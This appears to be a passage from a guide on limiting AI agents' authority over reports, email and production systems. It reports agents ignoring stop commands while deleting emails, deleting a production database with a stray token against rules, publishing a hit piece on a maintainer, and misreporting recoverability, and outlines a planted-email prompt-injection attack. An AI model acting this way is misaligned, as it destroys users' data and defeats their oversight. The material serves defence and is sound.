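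Lawyers keep making similar mistakes, even though signing a court filing is an obvious point at which to review it. In a New York trademark suit described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief were invented. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations despite warnings, the judge entered judgment against his client in February 2026. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the false citations.

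Adding human reviewers doesn't help if each assumes that another has checked the work. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois brief that several partners reviewed. The partner who drafted it with ChatGPT knew that colleagues would read it, while the lead lawyer didn't think his final review included checking the cases. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000. The Straits Times reports that in a Louisiana case, a clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, though it still contained seven false or misrepresented quotations.

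Charlotin's database listed 2,184 such cases on 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of the year. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed or discussed the problem, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

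In the third failure, nobody reviewed the text before publication. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. 404 Media quotes the agent's complaint that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* preserves part of the statement. The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work, because reading the blog was easier than receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator therefore reviewed the agent's work only after it was public. The agent ran in an isolated workspace with its own accounts, which protected the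 operator's data but not Shambaugh. It kept running for six days after the attack. Nobody has verified the operator's statement, though it fits what the agent did.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its post rather than his own account. This is an informal count by the person attacked, but it suggests why taking a post down later may not repair the damage. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and had to withdraw the article. Checking each quotation against his blog would have prevented that.

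### When the organisation is bound by the text

In law, an agent is a person or company with power to change the legal position of another, the principal, for example by making a contract. Under the common law of countries such as England, Canada and the United States, an agent can bind the principal in three main ways. A shop owner gives her employee *actual authority* by telling him he may order kettles. He has *apparent authority* if her conduct, such as giving him the title of buyer, leads a supplier to reasonably believe he may order them, even if she has privately forbidden it. If she learns of an unauthorised order and accepts it, she is bound by *ratification*.

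An AI system is not an agent in this sense, because the law does not recognise software as a person. It can't owe duties or pay damages, so anyone seeking damages has to claim against the people or company behind it. The best-known decision on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

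In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. Rivers found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation* because it owed the customer a duty of care, carelessly gave him misleading information, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on that information. The link to the correct page was no defence, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

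The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract, and its ruling does not make a company liable for every error. The airline also argued that its terms protected it but never produced them, so a defendant that did produce its terms might do better. Commentators disagree about how much weight the decision deserves. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, considers it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, while Sookman (2024) sees an incremental extension of earlier law on automated tools. The shop would be unwise to rely on winning such an argument. If its agent publishes a three-year guarantee, a customer who relied on the page is unlikely to accept the excuse that the agent had been privately instructed not to change guarantees.

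*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a later American case, *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiff claimed that a company supplying AI software to screen job applicants, rather than the software itself, had acted as an employer's agent. In July 2024, a federal court let the claim proceed without deciding who was right.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a "legal attribution gap" remains, because technical records can show that an agent had permission to use a system without showing who is responsible for its actions. They propose a registry linking each agent to a responsible person. The gap is small for the shop's own website, as it was for Air Canada's, but much wider for an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator nobody could identify at first.

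Signatures need the strictest limit because other people rely on them as proof that someone has taken responsibility. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a lawyer who let others use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court held that he could not delegate those duties. The shop should therefore let the agent prepare contracts for the owner to sign, without giving the agent access to signing passwords or electronic signatures.

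### Whether to tell readers that AI wrote it

The case for disclosure is strongest when readers want a particular person's judgement. Authors who submit a paper to a conference, for example, are promised an expert's opinion, and an AI-written review doesn't give them one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, half classified as human-written and half as AI-written. The AI reviews gave higher average scores (4.43 against 4.13) and emphasised different strengths and weaknesses.

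A disclosure rule is difficult to enforce, though. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested AI-writing detectors. The best one caught only 70% of fully AI-generated reviews and wrongly flagged 4.6% of those written by people and polished by AI. According to the same paper, the widely quoted estimate that AI wrote 21% of the ICLR reviews probably includes reviews with only partial AI help. This problem also weakens the comparison of scores, which relied on a similar classification.

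Readers can also learn very little from a disclosure. "Produced with AI" could mean that a model corrected the punctuation or that it came up with the conclusions. Executives have long signed letters that their staff wrote, and few readers care who wrote a product page. A label may make readers distrust a text that people have checked thoroughly.

In *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence*, Rajiv answers the first of these objections by labelling authorship instead of process. Messages that Rajiv writes and sends personally have no label. All others are labelled either as Rajiv's own words or as words the agent wrote on instruction. A label may claim only what happened, and must claim less in doubtful cases, but even an honest label doesn't make the contents correct. Rajiv later tightened a separate rule and now has to see the exact text of every message the agent sends.

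The shop could leave its product pages unlabelled and disclose AI authorship where a reader would otherwise assume personal experience or expert judgement. In the kettle report, it could write: "An AI system drafted this report. Our staff checked every source, and the owner approved the final text." Readers would then know who is responsible, but the statement is honest only if the staff did check every source. According to BusinessNow.mt, the original Deloitte report did not mention AI, but the revised version did. An earlier disclosure would have given the department a reason to examine the footnotes, though it would not have corrected them.

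### A policy for a ten-page public report

Assume that the kettle report has 4,000 words and 20 sources. The times below are illustrative and count only the staff's work.

| Step | Who does it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Write the brief: the purpose, the facts to include and the material to keep private | Owner | 15 |
| Draft and revise in a private file | Agent | 0 |
| Open all 20 sources and check the claims and quotations | Employee | 60 |
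| Read the whole report against the list of required facts | The buyer, who knows kettles | 40 |
| Check confidential details, promises and the foreword | Owner | 15 |
| Make corrections and format the document | Agent | 0 |
| Compare the result with the version the staff checked, and open any new source | Employee | 15 |
| Approve the exact file and publish it | Owner | 5 |

The work takes two and a half hours in total, which costs $100 at $40 an hour. If it catches half of all serious errors and each would cost the shop $20,000, it pays for itself when more than one report in 100 would otherwise contain a serious error.

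The agent's account can edit the draft but not publish it, and any edit after the comparison requires a new one. If the employee finds even one invented source, a person should find a replacement or cut the claim rather than let the agent choose a replacement unsupervised. The Louisiana lawyer's mistake was to let the same tool fix its own errors.

The time for review also has to be available before the deadline. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports on a Delaware lawyer who said he had received a brief with false citations at the last minute. The judge fined the lawyer's two colleagues $3,000 each and spared him, but found that all three had broken professional rules. If the shop has only an hour left, it should publish a shorter report with fewer sources or wait a day.

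## Reading, sending and deleting email

An inbox keeps receiving messages, mostly from people outside the shop, whereas a report stays in a folder until someone publishes it. An agent that handles the shop's email can also read, send and delete messages as well as write them, and the shop should decide on each of these powers separately.

| Power | What can go wrong | Can someone undo it? | Starting point |
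|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Private messages leak, or a stranger's text influences the agent | Not once data has left | Allow, except for account-recovery messages |
| Label | A complaint ends up in the wrong queue | Yes | Allow |
| Archive | A message that needed an answer disappears from view | Yes, if someone notices in time | Allow in small numbers |
| Draft | A bad draft misleads the person who sends it | Yes | Allow |
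| Send, reply or forward | Data leaks, or the shop makes a false promise | No | A person approves |
| Delete | The shop loses its only record of an agreement | For 30 days, from the bin | A person approves; the agent can't empty the bin |
| Use messages that reset passwords or confirm transactions | The agent takes over another account or completes a payment | Often not | Withhold |

Products often bundle these powers. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported in August 2026 that Claude, once connected to a Gmail account, could search, read and label messages, write drafts, and send, reply to and forward email. By default, Claude asked before sending anything, though owners of business accounts could let their staff turn that off. Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, warns that letting Claude send without approval could cause problems. In October, Anthropic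 announced an automated check for most Claude apps that replaces approval of each action, so the shop should look at its current settings rather than rely on a description from the summer.

### Why reading needs limits too

Reading email can be risky even though it changes nothing in the mailbox, because anyone who knows the shop's address can put text in front of the agent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents within bounds, divides an email agent's tools by this risk. It treats the contact list and saved drafts as trusted, because the mail program manages them, and messages and attachments as untrusted, because outsiders may have written them. A draft deserves less trust, however, once the agent has copied a customer's words into it.

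An agent with access to the mailbox can also get into other accounts. If someone at the shop forgets the password to the payment service, the service emails a link for choosing a new one. An agent that can read the message and open web pages can use that link, even though the shop never gave it the payment password. It could also use an emailed login code or confirm an order when a supplier requests it.

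The shop can direct these messages to a second mailbox that the agent can't open. Changing the recovery address at each important service is safer than filtering the main inbox, because a filter misses messages whose wording doesn't match its rules. Staff can also get login codes from an app instead of by email, although many services will still reset a forgotten password by email.

An agent that can't send email may still leak what it has read. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent email and managed files on their own, found that the agents sometimes disclosed sensitive information in the files and summaries they wrote, or posted it in the wrong place, such as a public channel. If the shop's agent writes a morning summary for all staff, it shouldn't read the mailbox in which the owner discusses salaries.

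### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an agent removed hundreds of messages from Summer Yue's inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was running OpenClaw, a popular agent, on her Mac mini.

Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. She then asked the agent to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue believes the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which the software compresses its record of the job, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

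The software developer Simon Willison reproduced her post and a screenshot of the chat on his blog. According to Willison (2026), the agent wrote a command labelled "Nuclear option", which would bin everything older than 15 February except the messages on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked it what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on and wrote itself a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down every process on it.

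She then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It replied that it did, that it had violated the instruction, and that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That reply is poor evidence of what was in the agent's record during the deletions, because Yue had just restated the instruction in her question. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's AI incident register, classes the case as actual harm.

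Yue blamed compaction, which is a plausible but unproven cause. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she said she might have missed one. Experiments support the compaction explanation, though. *Lost in Context Compaction* recreated the situation with a mailbox agent and a scripted user who never approved a deletion. The researchers continued 20 saved sessions in five ways each. No session contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 of the 100 continuations did afterwards. In *The Missing Boundary*, the share of runs with lost control reached 87% when summaries left out the agents' limits.

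Repeating the rule after compaction helps only partly. In the mailbox experiment, 13 of the 100 continuations with such a reminder still contained a deletion. In one, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight messages.

### What would have protected the inbox

Yue wanted suggestions, so the agent only needed to read her email. A read-only credential would have prevented every deletion with almost no inconvenience to her, since she could have granted permission to archive and delete after seeing its suggestions.

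If she wanted the agent to be able to archive and delete messages from the start, the mail software should have held each request until she pressed a button. Her instruction described this kind of review, but it relied on the model to comply. A cap of 20 removals an hour would have cut the loss from hundreds of messages to 20. A working stop button on her phone would have helped less, because the agent was already deleting messages by the time she noticed.

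OpenClaw responded by writing a "hard rule" into its memory file to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule works only if the model remembers and follows it, and the 13 deletions after a reminder suggest that it may not. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success had made her overconfident. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so those weeks had never tested the step she believes failed.

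### How a planted email works

Nobody attacked Yue's agent, but an inbox gives attackers an easy way in. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes how a prompt injection could take over an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. Applied to the shop, the attack would go like this:

1. An attacker sends a message to the shop's public address. It looks like spam but includes text meant for the agent.
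2. The agent opens it while doing something useful, such as summarising the morning's mail.
3. The model treats the planted text as part of its instructions.
4. It searches the inbox for private messages, as it is allowed to do.
5. It forwards them to the attacker with its normal sending tool.

The attacker doesn't need the shop's password. *Agents of Chaos* traces the weakness to how a language model takes in text. Instructions and data arrive in one stream, and nothing in it reliably separates the employee's request from a stranger's.

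A planted message can mislead an agent without containing a command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes messages that the agent mistakes for instructions from messages that only sway its judgement. For example, a false email might mention in passing that the owner has agreed to a supplier's new bank details. The agent has to read the supplier's mail to do its job, and the false claim can lead it to the wrong conclusion. A filter that looks for commands would let this email through.

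The same paper proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it, then blocking any email that would send it to an unauthorised destination. This would stop the fifth step even if the first four had succeeded, but not a harmful message that contains no marked data, such as a fake discount offer to every customer.

### Two powers out of three

Meta's rule is that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session:

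- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable way of checking them. The attack on Email-Bot requires all three, so the shop can prevent it by giving up any one:

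| What the shop gives up | How the agent would work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from approved senders | It can't handle a complaint from a new customer |
| Private data | It answers from the public website and can't see orders or old messages | It can explain the refund policy but can't look up a payment |
| Sending freely | It reads everything and writes drafts, and a person approves them or the software restricts recipients | Staff have to read the drafts |

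Only the last option lets the agent handle the kettle complaint. Trusting only approved senders doesn't guarantee safety either, because an attacker may have taken over a regular supplier's account. The limit applies to each session, meaning one run with a fresh record, so the shop could also divide the work between sessions. It would then have to check whatever passes between them, because that material could contain a planted instruction.

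An agent that can read and delete email in a normal inbox already has all three powers, because deleting changes something. The rule would therefore have required supervision for Yue's agent, although Meta designed the rule to protect against attackers and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Yue's agent could have deleted just as much from a mailbox full of messages from friends.

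Willison, the developer who later publicised Yue's case, welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). His own earlier warning, the "lethal trifecta", covers only the theft of private data, while Meta's third property also includes harmful changes. He soon objected, and repeated on the forum Hacker News (simonw, 2025), that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, when it can do harm without any private data. For example, a stranger's message could lead an agent to change the shop's opening hours on its public website.

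The security company Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta itself mentions users who blindly confirm warnings, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Filters have a poor record too. Willison reports on *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, repeatedly adjusting each attack to get through. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adjusted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

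These findings support restricting recipients in software rather than relying on approval or filters. If the agent can write only to the address on the customer's order, an inattentive employee can't approve a message to an attacker at another address.

### A test of 72 attacks

Newer systems resist planted text much better, according to a test by Trajectory Labs that Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data, fraud or stolen passwords.

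| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models with the automated reviewer | 0% |
| The same models without added safeguards, on average | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with its automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

All of these were coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, using a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, so Anthropic describes the results as a measure of the models rather than of complete products. It also notes that OpenAI later released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the result. The test didn't cover email agents, which work with different tools and a mailbox full of private messages.

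Zero successes in 720 attempts still leaves some risk. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate as high as 0.4% would produce no successes about one time in 20. The attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger than that. Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the systems it was testing. The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* looked strong until the attackers adapted to them. The result is a good reason to choose a more resistant agent, but it doesn't justify letting one read strangers' mail, see every order and write to anyone without a check.

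### How well people check drafts

Under the draft option, the shop depends on whoever reads the drafts. Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review with primary-care doctors in a 2025 simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* and summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors.

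On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each one got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

One patient's message described a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Five of the 20 doctors noticed the mistake. The advice may look reasonable to someone who reads only the draft, since the mistake is apparent only when the advice is compared with the symptoms. This suggests that the shop's employee should read the customer's message and decide roughly how to answer before opening the draft, though the study didn't test that.

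The study was small, and no real patient was at risk. Participants caught about 33% of the wrong emails, which is between the catch rates of 14% and 60% in the earlier experiments on approving actions.

AI-drafted replies can take up time as well as save it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare workers in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that in real use, clinicians adopted few drafts, edited nearly all of those they sent and did not consistently save time.

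Many of those studies used older models such as GPT-4, but the problem may persist. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the reply, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The shop could have its agent draft replies only to messages that need an answer, and could time a few replies written with and without drafts before assuming that drafts help.

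### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Safin and Balta describe a public body that let its agent send email without approval. The agent receives documents, emails with attachments, and receipts. It decides which department is responsible for each item, writes a summary, and emails the item and summary to that department. One part of the system writes the summary. Another combines it with the results of older classification software and explains the choice of department in ordinary language, so that someone can check it later.

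The designers first considered a fixed review point, where an expert would confirm each department before the email went out. As the classifier became more accurate, they expected so few misdirected items that they left this review out of the working system. An item now goes to an expert if the classifier's confidence in it falls below a set threshold, and the agent sends the rest itself. The software also blocks the agent from changing anything outside this job.

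The design is less risky than it sounds because the agent chooses among known departments of the same organisation instead of writing to strangers. The shop could use the same design to forward complaints to the warehouse or accounts department.

The classifier's confidence would be a poor way to decide which replies to customers need a check, because the classifier can be confident and wrong, and then nobody sees the item. A misleading message could also make it confidently choose the wrong department. Safin and Balta don't report the threshold or how many items were misrouted, so their example doesn't show how well such a system works. A shop that copies it should have someone check a few of the confident decisions each week, because checking only the doubtful ones won't show how often the classifier is confidently wrong.

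### Where to put the review points

Confidence is less useful than the type of action for deciding what a person should see. Six types deserve a review or a ban:

- **New recipients.** The software should hold any message to an address that isn't on the customer's order or the staff list. It shouldn't count everyone who has written to the shop as known, or an attacker could qualify by sending the first email.
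- **Attachments.** The reviewer has to open the file, since a harmless name can hide raw customer records. Forwarded messages need the same care because they may carry old attachments and a long private exchange underneath.
- **Commitments** such as refunds, delivery dates or admissions of fault. After Air Canada's experience with its chatbot, the shop should assume it will have to honour them. A word filter will catch "refund" but miss "we'll make this right", so a person should read every reply to a complaint.
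- **Bulk actions.** The software should count messages across the whole session and pause at, say, 20. A limit on each tool call would not have stopped Yue's agent, which could have worked through the inbox one small batch after another.
- **Deletions.** A person approves the list before messages go to the bin, and the agent's account can't empty it.
- **Account recovery.** The agent shouldn't receive these messages, so no one has to approve their use. If one reaches the main inbox anyway, staff should deal with it themselves.

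A reply can belong to more than one type. If the agent apologises to a new customer and attaches the payment record, the employee has to check the address, the file and anything the apology promises, and 30 seconds may not be enough.

### Drafts, delays and samples

The shop can check outgoing mail in three ways, which differ mainly in when a mistake comes to light.

With *draft-only* access, the agent can't send anything. In Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox*, Claude goes through new mail every hour and drafts replies for the user to review and send. Draft-only access is the safest of the three against a planted instruction to forward private mail, but it takes the most time. The doctors' results also show that pressing "send" doesn't prove someone has read the text.

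*Delayed sending* holds each message for a set period, such as an hour, during which an employee can cancel it. This suits routine replies, like confirming that a parcel has left. If nobody checks the queue, mistaken messages still go out, only later. The shop should therefore pause the countdown overnight and require explicit approval for messages to new recipients.

Reviewing a random sample of sent mail can reveal that the agent has started misquoting the returns policy before it misinforms hundreds of customers, but it can't undo the leak of a file. Software other than the agent should draw the sample, because an agent that picks its own could leave out its mistakes.

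### A day of 100 actions

Suppose the agent takes 100 actions on a quiet day, not counting the messages it reads. Ten are replies to customers. The other 90 are labels, archived messages and unsent drafts. At 30 seconds each, approving all 100 would take the employee 50 minutes.

Instead, he could review the ten replies before they go out, which takes five minutes, and check a random nine of the other 90 afterwards, which takes four and a half. Together they take 9.5 minutes, less than a fifth of the time.

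To see what risk remains, assume as before that 2% of actions are wrong, a wrong email costs $500, a wrong label or wrongly archived message costs $1, and each check costs $0.50. Assume also that the employee catches a third of the mistakes he looks at, as the doctors did.

The agent makes an average of 0.2 mistakes a day in the ten replies. The employee misses two-thirds of these mistakes, so a wrong email reaches a customer about once every seven or eight working days, at an average cost of $67 a day. Having him approve all 100 actions would leave this risk unchanged, or increase it if the extra requests tired him.

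Among the other 90 actions, the agent makes 1.8 mistakes a day, and all of them take effect before anyone looks. Approving all 90 would cost $45 and prevent $0.60 of loss. The nine sampled checks cost $4.50, which is also more than the losses from the mistakes they find, but they may reveal a new fault. The sample has only a one in ten chance of including any single mistake, but if an update caused ten of the 90 actions to go wrong in one day, it would have about a two in three chance of including at least one of them.

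The employee would do better to use some of the saved time on the ten replies. Spending two minutes on each would add 15 minutes a day, worth $15, and bring the whole job to 24.5 minutes. If that raised his catch rate to 60%, it would prevent a further $27 of loss a day.

This depends on the software putting the right actions among the ten. If it mistook an email containing a customer's bank details for a routine internal note, there would be a 90% chance that nobody checked it and a 10% chance that someone checked it only after it was sent. The shop should therefore put an action among the 90 only if the agent's account can't use it to send anything outside the shop or permanently delete anything.

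## Changing servers, databases and deployed software

A mistaken email usually reaches one customer, but a faulty change to the shop's website or database can affect every customer at once. The website runs on a *server*, a computer that answers requests from visitors' browsers. Software on the server reads and changes the database, which holds the orders and payments. *Deploying* software means putting a new version into service.

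Most organisations keep at least two copies of their servers, databases and software. *Production* is the live system that customers use. *Staging* is a test copy with made-up customer data, where people try out a change first. Moving the change from staging to production is called *promotion*. Testing in staging is safe only if the two copies are separate. If an agent working in staging can find a password for production, its mistakes can affect real customers' orders.

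Backups limit how much a mistake can destroy, but only for as long as they are kept. Railway, a company that hosts servers and databases, offers daily backups that it keeps for six days, weekly ones that it keeps for 27 and monthly ones that it keeps for 89. If an agent scrambles the shop's customer records and nobody notices for ten days, every daily copy contains the damage, and the shop has to restore an older weekly one.

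In a *gradual release*, a small share of visitors, such as 1%, get the new version before everyone else does. The old version stays ready, so switching back takes minutes. Switching back fixes a broken checkout page, but it doesn't restore records that the new version deleted.

### Six steps of authority

| Step | Example | What a mistake does | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Find out why the checkout is slow | May expose customer details or passwords | None, if the account can only read and the logs hide secrets |
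| Propose a change | Write the commands for a new database column | Nothing until someone runs them | None until then |
| Change staging | Try a new checkout page | Breaks the rehearsal copy | None, if the credentials don't work in production |
| Change production | Deploy the new checkout page | Affects every visitor | A person approves the list of changes and the promotion |
| Delete data | Remove old orders | May destroy the only copy | Two people approve, and the deletion waits |
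| Grant access | Give a supplier's program a login | Gives someone else any of the powers above | Two people approve; the agent can't do it |

Granting access comes last because an agent that can widen its own permissions can remove the other limits. It can then reach the production database, and perhaps the backups.

Even read-only access needs some preparation. A log may include whatever a visitor typed into a search box, so a stranger can plant instructions for the agent there as easily as in an email. A large search can also slow the live database, which is a reason to let the agent search a copy.

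### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage space that holds a database's files, though Crane writes that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

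To do this, the agent needed a credential, and it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. Crane says he did not know the token could also delete volumes.

The agent sent one command to Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume containing the production data within nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the customer's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could still restore was three months old.

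The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway did recover the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that it keeps separate "disaster backups" off site, even for customers who have not set up any backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still writing that Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

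Press reports differ from these accounts on two points. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. That matches Crane's first post but not his later message announcing the recovery, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misread command to "clean up unused resources", which Crane's post doesn't mention.

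The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible but, like the reply from Yue's agent, weak evidence of why it ran the command. The episode is clearer evidence that written rules can fail to prevent a deletion. Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own rules both prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested, and the agent ran the command anyway.

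### Which measures would have stopped it

A token that could change only web addresses would have prevented the deletion, because Railway's software would have refused the command. But Railway didn't offer one. Its narrower tokens limit the holder to one workspace, project or environment, and The Daily WTF points out that even the narrowest can do anything within its environment, including deleting volumes. A token limited to staging would have protected the production data, but any token that could change web addresses in production could also have deleted volumes there. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available and that Railway's set-up process didn't make the narrower ones obvious.

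*A confirmation outside the agent* would probably have worked too. Crane wants one that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. A confirmation box wouldn't be enough, because an agent can type "DELETE" into it. Someone who knew the agent was working in staging would have had good reason to refuse a request to delete a production volume. People do approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, but this request would have been rare and easy to understand.

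Abdelwahab notes that companies' automatic deployment programs rely on Railway's software carrying out each command immediately. Confirming every deletion in staging by text message would delay routine work, so it makes sense to require confirmation only in production.

With *delayed deletion*, Crane could have restored the volume that afternoon, although PocketOS would still have gone offline. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that customers made on its website, but not those sent by programs. It had reason to know this was dangerous. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, described deleting the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

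Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to these commands. A delay interrupts nobody, but it helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Railway's delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. When a customer deleted data with a command inside the database, Railway replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the PocketOS case had been a very different scenario.

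*Separate backups* would have limited the loss, though they would not have prevented the deletion either. With a daily copy at another company, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings. Railway eventually recovered the data from its off-site copies, but Crane could not restore them himself and didn't know whether they would help. The shop should keep its backup out of the agent's reach and practise restoring it.

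The shop should set up the delay and the backup first, because they still help if a credential turns out to be more powerful than anyone realised. It should then set up the narrow token, since that prevents the outage as well as the loss.

### Other deletions

An earlier case shows why people shouldn't rely on the agent during recovery. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to a user named Lemkin. As Fortune (2025) reported, the agent told him restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive said the company had added safeguards.

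Newer models still make this kind of mistake. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server also reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television series. These news reports don't show how often agents delete live data.

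### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon and the press give different accounts of a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Four people told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder, which relays the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

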